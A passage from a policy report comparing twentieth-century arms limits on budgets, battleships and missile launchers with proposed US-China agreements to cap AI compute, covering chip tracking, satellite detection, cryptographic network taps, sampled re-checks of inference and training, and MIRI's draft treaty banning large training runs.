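A foreign government that feared the United States might suddenly return to full speed would want limits that applied to both countries. States negotiated such limits on weapons several times in the twentieth century. Plans to cap military budgets failed, but limits on ships and missile launchers held for years. The parties kept competing in areas the treaties did not cover.

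### Limiting the money

A limit on total military spending covers every kind of weapon, whereas a state that agrees only to build fewer battleships can spend the savings on submarines or better guns. For this reason, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, considered budget limits at the disarmament conference it opened in Geneva in 1932. A draft convention would have capped each state's yearly defence spending, with separate caps on equipment for armies and navies.

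The conference asked a committee of budget experts how such caps could work. The League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933) draws on the accounts of 29 of the 60 states at the conference, which together did about 90% of the world's military spending. The experts thought that outsiders could check a state's total fairly accurately from its published accounts if every state filled in a standard form. But they did not think anyone could use the totals to compare two states, writing that "armament expenditure is not a criterion for comparing armaments."

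Exchange rates were one reason arms budgets were hard to compare between countries. The committee imagined that Britain spent £100 million and France 12.5 billion francs in each of two years. Between those years, Britain left the gold standard and the pound fell. British spending therefore dropped by 26.5% when measured in francs, and French spending rose by 38.6% when measured in pounds. Prices at home had barely moved, so each country's unchanged budget could buy about as many arms as before.

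Prices also differed for reasons unrelated to military strength. A volunteer army costs more than a conscript army of the same size because it has to attract recruits. Even within Britain, two torpedo boats from the state dockyard at Portsmouth cost about £226 per ton, compared with about £200 for two from the private firm Vickers.

Some military spending was hard to find because civil ministries and colonies paid for part of a country's defence, and governments subsidised private arms factories. To keep the rules precise, the committee left out general spending that might also help in a war. It saw no need to count the military share of services such as road upkeep, because the sums were very small. The German expert objected that nobody could separate some important military items from this wider "war potential", and that each government would therefore decide for itself what to report.

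Timing also caused problems. A state could take delivery of guns one year and pay for them later, so the committee wanted to count unpaid deliveries against the limit. A state could also finish an expensive fortress and spend part of the savings on artillery for it, so its budget would fall while its armaments grew. Audited figures would take at least 14 months to arrive. The German and Italian experts warned that if the limit applied to an average over several years, the final check might come six or seven years late.

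The committee did think that comparing one country's figures from year to year would give useful information about changes in its armaments. The American expert would accept publishing budgets but not limiting them, and the German, Italian and Japanese experts wanted four or five years of publication before anyone reconsidered limits. Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the budget convention never came into being.

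The Soviet Union revived the idea in 1973, proposing that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give part of the savings to developing countries. The UN General Assembly's *Reduction of the military budgets of States permanent members* (1973) records 83 votes in favour, two against and 38 abstentions. Of the five permanent members, only the Soviet Union voted in favour. China voted against, and the United States, Britain and France abstained. A British minister later told Parliament that the proposal ignored differences in how states calculate their budgets and the lack of information about some of them, according to Hansard (1977).

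The Soviet government published a single figure for defence spending, about 17 billion roubles in 1977. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* estimated actual spending that year at 53 to 58 billion, in 1970 prices. If the CIA was right, a 10% cut in the published figure would have been about 3% of actual spending, and no outsider could have confirmed even that cut.

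UN experts then designed a form to make military budgets comparable. It divided spending by branch of the armed forces and by purpose, such as operating costs, procurement and research. The United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1980) shows that fourteen states tested the form, none of them from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The General Assembly adopted it in December 1980 as a first step towards agreed cuts. Western states insisted on comparable figures before any negotiation, and the Warsaw Pact refused.

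The cuts never happened, and the form remained in use as a voluntary way to build confidence. On average, only 23 states a year returned it in the 1980s, according to *Promoting Further Openness and Transparency in Military Matters* (United Nations, 2010). By September 2014, 49 of the UN's 193 members had returned it that year, according to *Military Expenditure* by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Some governments may see little use in filling in a long form that no longer leads to anything. Secrecy may not be the main reason for the low response, since many governments give their budgets to SIPRI but not to the UN.

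### Why the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet spending

The CIA could not rely on the published Soviet budget, so its analysts counted tanks, missiles, ships and troops, largely from satellite photographs and other intelligence. They estimated what each would cost and converted the result into roubles. Using this method, the CIA estimated in the early 1970s that defence took about 6 to 8% of the Soviet Union's gross national product (GNP), the total output of its economy.

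In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending to between 11 and 13% of GNP. Its analysts had learned that Soviet weapons cost about twice as many roubles as they had assumed, so the same tanks and missiles took up about twice as much of the economy.

Soviet arms factories were therefore much less efficient than the CIA had thought, which was good news for the United States. But the new figure also meant that Soviet leaders were willing to bear a far heavier burden, which alarmed some Americans. The estimate for those years kept changing, and by 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency put the military share of Soviet GNP in the early 1970s at 12 to 14%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. Unlike a treaty limiting tanks, a treaty limiting each side to a given share of GNP would have needed rewriting each time the estimate changed.

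### The battleship limits of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty limited ships directly. The United States, Britain and Japan had each begun an expensive programme to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns. In February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy on the totals below, which come from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

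| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Apart from a few listed exceptions, nobody could start building one until November 1931. The negotiators measured tonnage by "standard displacement", which included a ship's crew, ammunition and stores but not its fuel, so navies that had to cross oceans did not lose out by carrying more fuel.

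Surplus ships had to be sunk, broken up or turned into targets. States had six months to remove the guns and other fighting equipment, and another year to finish disposing of the ships. The United States abandoned 11 unfinished capital ships and converted two more into aircraft carriers.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a replacement ship, how large the ship would be and when it was complete. A battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that thousands of people could see, so a government that tried to build an extra one in secret would probably have been caught.

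Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the treaty also restrained its strongest rival. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The treaty also barred new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the American-held Philippines and Guam. Without strong bases there, the American fleet would have had difficulty fighting near Japan, so Japan was more secure with 60% of the American tonnage than it would have been without the limits on bases.

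The savings were large, though the treaty was only one cause. The US Navy's spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 fiscal year to about $333 million in 1923, and stayed below $400 million for the rest of the decade. But the country was also demobilising after the First World War, and Congress might well have refused to pay for all the planned ships even without the treaty.

### From battleships to cruisers, carriers and torpedoes

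Cruisers were smaller, faster warships. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. Navies soon treated those limits as the standard design and built large cruisers that few of them had planned before 1922. Britain, Japan and the United States met in Geneva in 1927 to negotiate further limits on cruisers but failed to agree, mainly because Britain wanted many small ones and the United States wanted fewer large ones.

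The United States, Britain and Japan agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930. The treaty allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12. It also extended the pause in building capital ships through 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan then built its Mogami class, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and so counted as light cruisers. Its engineers had designed the ships to take 8-inch guns later, so Japan could keep to its heavy-cruiser limit on paper while preparing ships that it could quickly turn into heavy cruisers. Japan fitted the larger guns once the treaties had lapsed.

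The Washington treaty also favoured aircraft carriers. It let each country save money by converting two unfinished or surplus capital ships into large carriers, as the United States and Japan did. The treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count towards a country's carrier total. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to use this loophole, which the London treaty later closed. The negotiators had regarded carriers as experimental, but twenty years later carriers had replaced battleships as the most important ships in the Pacific war.

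Navies also competed on quality. Japan developed an oxygen-driven torpedo with several times the range of American ones, partly to make up for having fewer ships. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a tenth or more. Rivals could easily count these ships but had no right to check their tonnage.

The system ended because Japan no longer wanted it. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the 60% ratio, and they gained influence after the London treaty. In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, and Japan's relations with the other naval powers worsened. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and in December 1934 gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, so the Washington limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens that hid it. During the war, American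 intelligence still underestimated the size of the ship's guns.

The treaty prevented a battleship race for about 14 years. But Japan remained dissatisfied with its place in the ratio, and any government willing to wait two years could leave.

### Counting missile launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union had better ways to check on each other. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes). The Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States had 1,054.

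The negotiators counted launchers rather than missiles because satellites could photograph launchers. A silo is a large hole that takes many months to dig, while a missile can be hidden in a shed. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites had to photograph. Counting was also easier because the launchers belonged to governments, numbered in the low thousands and had no civilian use.

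Competition again moved to something the agreement did not count, the number of warheads on each missile. One launcher could hold a missile with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each. Together they could deliver 1,650 warheads, compared with 550 if the same launchers had held single-warhead missiles.

Later negotiators addressed this with counting rules. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that number, so nobody had to open every missile to get a total. The two sides also exchanged detailed lists of their forces and let inspectors visit bases to check them. In 1990 each side had more than 10,000 warheads under these rules. By December 2001, the United States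 and Russia had both cut their totals below the treaty's limit of 6,000.

### Which lessons apply to compute?

The budget talks are a reason not to cap capital expenditure on AI by treaty. An American and a Chinese company that each spent $10 billion would not get equal compute, because export controls bar the Chinese company from buying the best chips. The cap would also loosen as chips got cheaper. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a fixed yearly budget would buy about five times as much compute after five years. Spending figures would still be useful for following one country over time, as the League's experts found with arms budgets, but limits on the number of chips, their total speed or their electrical power would be much easier to compare between countries.

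States would need to design a physical limit carefully to avoid the cruiser problem. If two states capped each data centre at 100 megawatts but set no national total, a company that wanted a gigawatt could build ten 100-megawatt sites. If they capped the number of chips, companies would replace old chips with faster ones, much as the Americans put more warheads on each missile.

A cap on total peak speed, measured in FLOP/s, would cover both cases. Competition would then shift to better algorithms, which a hardware treaty can't limit, so the cap would have to fall over time just to hold capability steady.

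A treaty on AI computing power could adapt START's counting rule to avoid having to distinguish training from inference. It would count every AI chip of a given type at its full rated speed, regardless of what the chip was doing. Inspectors would have less to argue about, and a company would gain nothing by relabelling its research as customer service. But the chips Amazon uses to serve retail customers would count as much as those in a frontier developer's research cluster. Negotiators would have to set the ceiling high enough to leave room for ordinary business, and companies could still move chips from serving customers to training without exceeding it.

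The comparison with AI chips is weaker because governments owned the warships they scrapped in 1922, while companies own most AI chips in the United States and lenders have claims on many of them. The League's committee foresaw that a state might have to pay large compensation for cancelling a single warship contract. Cancelling AI contracts could cost governments far more, since Anthropic alone reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations in November 2026.

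Civilian use is an even greater difference. Scrapping a battleship eliminated shipyard jobs but did not interrupt shopping or medical care. The naval negotiators dealt with dual use in a single article, which barred governments from preparing merchant ships for heavy guns in peacetime. The League's experts left most civilian "war potential" out of their accounts. Negotiators on compute could not exclude civilian use, because the chips that serve customers make up most of what they would need to limit.

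Finally, chips age much faster than warships. The Washington treaty generally let states replace a capital ship after 20 years and called for a conference after eight years to consider new technology. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, and the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the capacity added each quarter would grow about sixfold in two years, the time between Japan's notice and its exit. So a compute treaty would need much more frequent reviews and a shorter notice period.

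The rapid ageing of chips would also help in some ways. Governments could reduce the amount of compute without scrapping anything, by limiting sales of new chips and letting old ones wear out. Hiding old chips would be less worthwhile too, because a secret store from 2026 would matter less each year unless its owner could secretly obtain new ones. By contrast, a battleship that a state had hidden in 1922 could have threatened its rivals for 20 years.

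## Could rival states check each other's computing power?

Two states that agreed to limit compute would have to keep new chips out of secret stockpiles, look for existing chips that nobody had reported, and check how the reported chips were being used. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use these three tasks to compare eight proposals for verification, or checking whether a party is keeping an agreement. Their principle is that someone must monitor any compute large enough to break the agreement. Success at one task does not make up for failure at another. If a state reported only half its chips, inspectors could watch those constantly and still learn nothing about the rest.

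### Tracking new chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies make them. TSMC, which makes nearly all the advanced processors, also dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to its installation in a declared data centre, a site that its owner has reported to the other parties and opened to checks. Most of the eight proposals include a register of where chips are.

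Such a register works like a stock count. Suppose TSMC packages a million AI chips in a quarter and inspectors later find 970,000 of them in declared data centres. Some of the missing 30,000 may be faulty or still in transit. But if they were all H100s in one hidden cluster, they could perform 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model, in just over three months. A register that accounts for 97% of chips is therefore too inaccurate to enforce a limit at that level.

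Koopmanschap and Barten think states could already do this, because in the worst case they could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. They also think a factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complicated to build in secret. They consider only technical feasibility, setting aside legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, which would be large for any halt at TSMC.

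Chinese factories are harder to monitor. Huawei supplies only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, but foreign officials cannot count chips that a Chinese company makes in China. Inspectors would have to enter the factories, and China would presumably demand the same access to plants in the United States. Only three of the eight proposals include factory inspections.

Checks can continue after a chip leaves the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that officials, exporters or accredited auditors could put in place in about a year. These methods check where a chip is, as the Chip Security Act's location checks would, who is using it and whether the use is allowed. Avellar and Grunewald think the methods could also help monitor an international agreement, but the methods are mainly meant to let American officials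 track American chips abroad. Under such an agreement, China would also want to know about the far larger number of chips inside the United States.

Both states would also have to check computing power in other countries. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. A register that covered only American and Chinese territory would have missed those chips.

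### Looking for chips that nobody has declared

Companies have already sold millions of AI chips without any international register. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how many can be traced from public information. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

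A government can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres hold about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%, partly because Epoch AI set out to document only the largest sites. A government that relied on the catalogue would not know where the other 17 million chips were.

Epoch AI finds candidate sites through public sources and earlier research, then confirms the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. The best visual clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Removing that heat requires large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents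 is much harder to pick out because it can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. It identified every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but acknowledge that this rests on a single analysis.

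Four misses are too few to establish a detection limit. A program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also cannot show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts detection starts to fail. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have other sources and can spend more effort on each building.

A search also produces false alarms. Suppose officials scan 100,000 buildings, 50 of which are undeclared data centres, and the program wrongly flags 1% of the rest. They would have to investigate about 1,000 false leads along with the 50 real ones. Electricity records can shorten the list, because a data centre draws nearly constant power and most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power. A foreign government can take satellite pictures without permission, but it would need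 the host country's cooperation to see electricity records.

These detection limits assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide. Informants then become more important, because many people have to know about a site that large. Five of the eight proposals include whistleblower protection. So does the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, which warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks.

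### What money trails could add

Only two of the eight proposals include financial intelligence, which means tracing payments, loans and the people behind them. Koopmanschap and Barten list it without assessing what it would contribute.

Financial and customs records could help a good deal at the scale that satellites can also detect. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, 10,000 chips cost $400 million, excluding the building. A private buyer spending that much usually leaves invoices, bank transfers, insurance policies and customs forms. Companies and banks keep many of these records for years, so investigators could use them to look for chips sold before an agreement began. They might also identify the owners of some of the 3.4 million chips that Epoch AI could not assign to a particular company.

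Lenders can be an especially useful source of evidence. Those financing Anthropic's chips, for example, need reliable records of how many racks exist and where they are, which an inspector could compare with the company's declaration. A company that had borrowed against 30,000 chips but declared 20,000 would have to explain the difference.

But tracing payments leads first to the buyer, who may rent the chips to someone else. The sums also give only a rough count of the chips, because $400 million buys 10,000 at $40,000 each and more than 13,000 at $30,000. Small purchases would be hard to notice, since a hundred chips cost about $4 million, an ordinary payment for a large company.

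Financial intelligence would also reveal more about American computing power than about Chinese computing power. American companies mostly buy chips with shareholders' and lenders' money, and publish much of what they spend. When a Chinese state company buys chips from Huawei through a Chinese bank, only China can read the records. A treaty could require both states to open such records to inspectors, though that would expose far more than the number of chips.

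### When would a missed site matter?

The importance of a hidden cluster depends on what the agreement forbids. Running at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. A run of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times as large and would take them nearly eight years.

| Hidden cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
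|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |

Four of the eight proposals limit the computation used in training, one to 10^24 FLOP, one to 10^25 and two to 10^27. To exceed a limit of 10^27 within a year, a cheating state would need about 100,000 H100s drawing roughly 100 megawatts, ten times the size at which Clymer's program worked reliably. A site drawing about 1 megawatt, a tenth of that reliable size, could exceed a limit of 10^24 in a month.

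The proposal with the lowest limit would require monitoring groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the rule leaves a wide margin. But nobody can find a group that small from the air, so enforcement would depend on sales records, honest declarations and informants.

A high limit makes small hidden sites harmless only for a while. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 1.25 × 10^26 in two years. The hidden 10,000-chip cluster could then train it in one year instead of eight, so its owner would finish five years sooner by waiting two years to start. According to IFP, training efficiency may be improving by a factor of ten or more each year. At that rate, waiting just one year would cut the run to under ten months. The owner would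 still have to learn the better methods, but other researchers might publish them.

If new chips were tracked reliably, none could reach hidden sites, so inspectors would need to search thoroughly only when the agreement began.

### Checking a declared data centre without reading its data

At a declared data centre, inspectors know where the chips are. As a last resort, they can make sure the chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. If the site keeps running, inspectors have to tell permitted work from forbidden work, and the company will not want a rival state to see its models or its customers' messages.

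Cryptography offers a way to reconcile these aims. According to Lawfare, one side can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. The idea has supporters in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

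*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a whole data centre. It builds on proposals for network taps, including the "digital perimeters" in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack and colleagues, 2025). The design relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from data. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically recover the data from the hash or find different data that gives the same one.

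Suppose an American company declares that a site only runs one permitted model for its customers, and Chinese inspectors want to check. The procedure would go roughly as follows.

1. The company declares which model it is running. The inspectors confirm that all data entering or leaving the site passes through agreed connections.
2. Taps on those connections capture the traffic, and a device calculates a hash of each piece.
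3. The inspectors receive the hashes and note the time. The company keeps the data itself. The record is now sealed, because the company cannot alter the data later without the hash failing to match.
4. The inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random, and the company has to produce the data behind them.
5. The data goes to a separate, secure cluster, where the inspectors cannot read it. The cluster recalculates the hashes, gives the recorded questions to the declared model and compares its answers with the recorded ones.
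6. The inspectors learn whether the data and the answers match, and nothing else about them.

The inspectors do not need to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* of them at random, their chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports one record in a thousand. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so a data centre that handles a hundred times as much traffic needs no more checks. Inspectors would need about 32,000 checks to have the same chance of catching a company that misreports one record in ten thousand.

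The taps are meant to stop a company from getting a secretly trained model out of the site, though they do not directly stop it from training one there. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits. If the company could send a million bits per second past the checks undetected, getting the model out would take about three months. At a thousand bits per second, it would take about 250 years. To slow such leaks, the device standardises message details that a sender could otherwise choose freely, including when messages are sent. The design also assumes that inspectors physically monitor the site.

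Storage would be a burden because the company would have to keep whatever the device hashes for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues note that chatbot services wrap each token they send to customers in about 200 bytes of packaging. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would therefore have to store about 200 terabytes of packaging every day.

A harder problem is that an honest repeat may not give the same answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. In a language model, the difference can occasionally change a word of the output. Inspectors who insist on identical answers will accuse honest companies, but if they allow differences, a company can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to other researchers.

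### Is checking inference enough?

The procedure above covers inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes growing interest in solving inference verification first, since it could support a worldwide pause on training. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers this technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

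Inspectors could check training by repeating samples of it. The developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals and give the inspectors a hash of each copy. The secure cluster would then repeat the declared training steps from one saved copy to test whether they produce the next one.

The more often a developer saves a copy of the model, the less of the training run inspectors have to repeat. If the developer saves a copy every hour during a 90-day run, the record has 2,160 intervals. If 1% of those contain false entries, inspectors would have to repeat about 275 intervals, an eighth of the run, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the developer saves a copy every minute, repeating 300 intervals gives the same chance and uses only about 0.2% of the run's compute. But the developer has to store 60 times as many copies, each perhaps several terabytes.

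Lui's warning against relying entirely on verifying inference is sensible for anyone who wants to slow AI development without stopping it. Foreign inspectors who could recognise only permitted inference could not, for example, confirm the AI Futures Project's split between capability and safety research. They would have to forbid both at monitored sites or trust the company's account of them.

### Whose chips can both sides trust?

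It would be simpler for each chip to use a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, called confidential computing, and IFP lists stronger versions among promising tools for verification.

But a signed report is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. Chinese inspectors would have to believe an American-designed chip's report about an American data centre, and China has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20. American inspectors would have the same doubts about Huawei. Nobody can patch a hidden alteration to a chip once the chip is in use. In a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, Ilhan and others found that no single method of checking for such alterations is sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

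Their own design does not need a processor that both sides trust. The company installs a passive splitter on the line that carries hashes to the inspectors. This piece of optical fibre diverts some of the light to a second cable, so the company can read everything the inspectors receive and confirm that it contains only the expected hashes. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them through a procedure like a joint coin toss, so neither can choose the outcome.

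Another advantage of taps is that companies could add them to existing sites. Cankaya and colleagues aim for a design that would work with 100,000 or more chips. New security features inside chips would take longer to spread. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips already in use when chips with those features go on sale will still supply 40% of the total a year later and 16% after two years.

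Simple power meters raise fewer questions of trust. IFP describes devices that could record how much power a data centre's equipment draws and infer what kind of work it is doing, without any sensitive data leaving the site. Ansari reports high accuracy for such methods, but that accuracy depends on the customer's cooperation, which a company breaking an agreement would not give. Meters would therefore be more useful for deciding where to inspect than for settling disputes.

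### From designs to working equipment

| Method | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tracing chips to owners through public information | In use; covers about 78% of frontier chips |
| Finding large sites in satellite images | In use; one analysis tested automatic recognition |
| Recognising training from power and network traffic | Tested with cooperative users |
| Signed reports from chips | On sale, but IFP wants more robust versions |
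| Sealing records with network taps | Designed as a complete system, but not yet built |
| Re-running samples of work to check them | Under research; exact repetition is still a problem |
| AI inspectors that read secret data, give a short answer and then erase their memory | Proposed |

Turning the tap designs into equipment may be quite cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively inexpensive parts. A demonstration would not show that the device could withstand a determined state, which is the harder test.

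IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the subject, and calls that count optimistic. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting in May on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The meeting also covered broader topics such as formal verification (using mathematical proof to check software), so many attendees probably work mainly in other fields.

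The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, some of them with existing hardware. It says rules on AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort and large investments. According to IFP, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. This is compatible with the Initiative's assessment, which describes what a few years of heavy investment could achieve.

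Chinese and Western researchers have begun to discuss the options together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues set out three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and audits fit under oversight, cryptographic evidence under proof, and monitoring equipment in chips or data centres under infrastructure. Combining them makes sense because their weaknesses differ. For example, a sealed record would expose a small training job that an inspector might overlook, but it would reveal nothing about a building that nobody has declared.

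Shih and colleagues also consider how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. An inspector could test the claim "No training run at this site exceeded 10^25 FLOP in March" if the site's records are complete, but "This company develops AI responsibly" is too vague to test. They say the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing, and discussion with public authorities and industry. Their paper is evidence that researchers on both sides can agree on a list of approaches, though neither government has adopted the list.

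IFP has the most detailed plan for the testing. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry that would fund prototypes and set deadlines. The price of hardware is a major obstacle for researchers, since a single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. The consortium would set up shared facilities, ideally including a cluster worth tens of millions of dollars, where engineers could test verification equipment and try to break it.

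The consortium would also organise a contest. Each team would receive a cluster of less than one megawatt and run real AI work on it under a mock agreement with the others. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement without getting caught or for proving that another team had broken it. This would test the equipment better than a laboratory demonstration, since every team would have the means and a reason to cheat. Afterwards, the consortium would coordinate construction of a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat its safeguards.

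IFP compares the proposed research to Project Vela, the American programme that developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. Vela's sensors could detect a nuclear explosion from a distance, but no sensor can yet detect from outside a data centre which model its chips are training. If states made an agreement before the new tools were ready, IFP would rely heavily on intelligence agencies to find large foreign clusters and learn how their owners use them. In the meantime, it wants American and Chinese officials to discuss which tools they would accept, and whether the two governments or an outside auditor would do the checking, in the AI dialogue announced in September.

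## Would a compute agreement between the United States and China hold?

Better verification equipment would let each government see whether the other was keeping an agreement, but it would not give either a reason to sign one, or to stay in it once leaving looked advantageous. Those reasons depend heavily on the terms, which vary widely among existing proposals. One would ban new models that cost more than about $1.4 million to train, while another would let companies keep building data centres for a decade.

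### Banning large training runs

The strictest detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Companies could keep running existing models for their customers during the halt, which could last for decades.

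At the two dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million and 10^22 about $14,000. A university group would therefore need permission even for a $14,000 experiment. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, would have been illegal to train. Scher and colleagues set the limits low on purpose because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do enormous harm.

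If algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and his colleagues estimated, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match R1 within 16 months. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Officials would enforce this ban with interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. It looks much harder to enforce than the limit on training, because researchers can start work on a new training method without using any chips, so a chip register wouldn't reveal it.

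The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, at first with no other members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries would keep everyone else from catching up for perhaps a couple of years. So the coalition would press other states to join, with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt superintelligence projects if necessary. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would not have to enforce it themselves. Governments would certainly argue over which measures are reasonable.

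Other proposals set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. A limit of 10^25 would have allowed both R1 and gpt-oss-120B. A training run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.4 billion and is ten times California's threshold for a frontier model, so that limit would affect only the largest projects. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, a draft from 2023, would have required states to regulate developers above a "Danger Threshold", forbid development above a "Moratorium Threshold", and ban human-level AI outright.

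Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their version of an agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, would hurt industry and financial markets, and could expose secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not exist yet.

### Plan A: keep building, in the open

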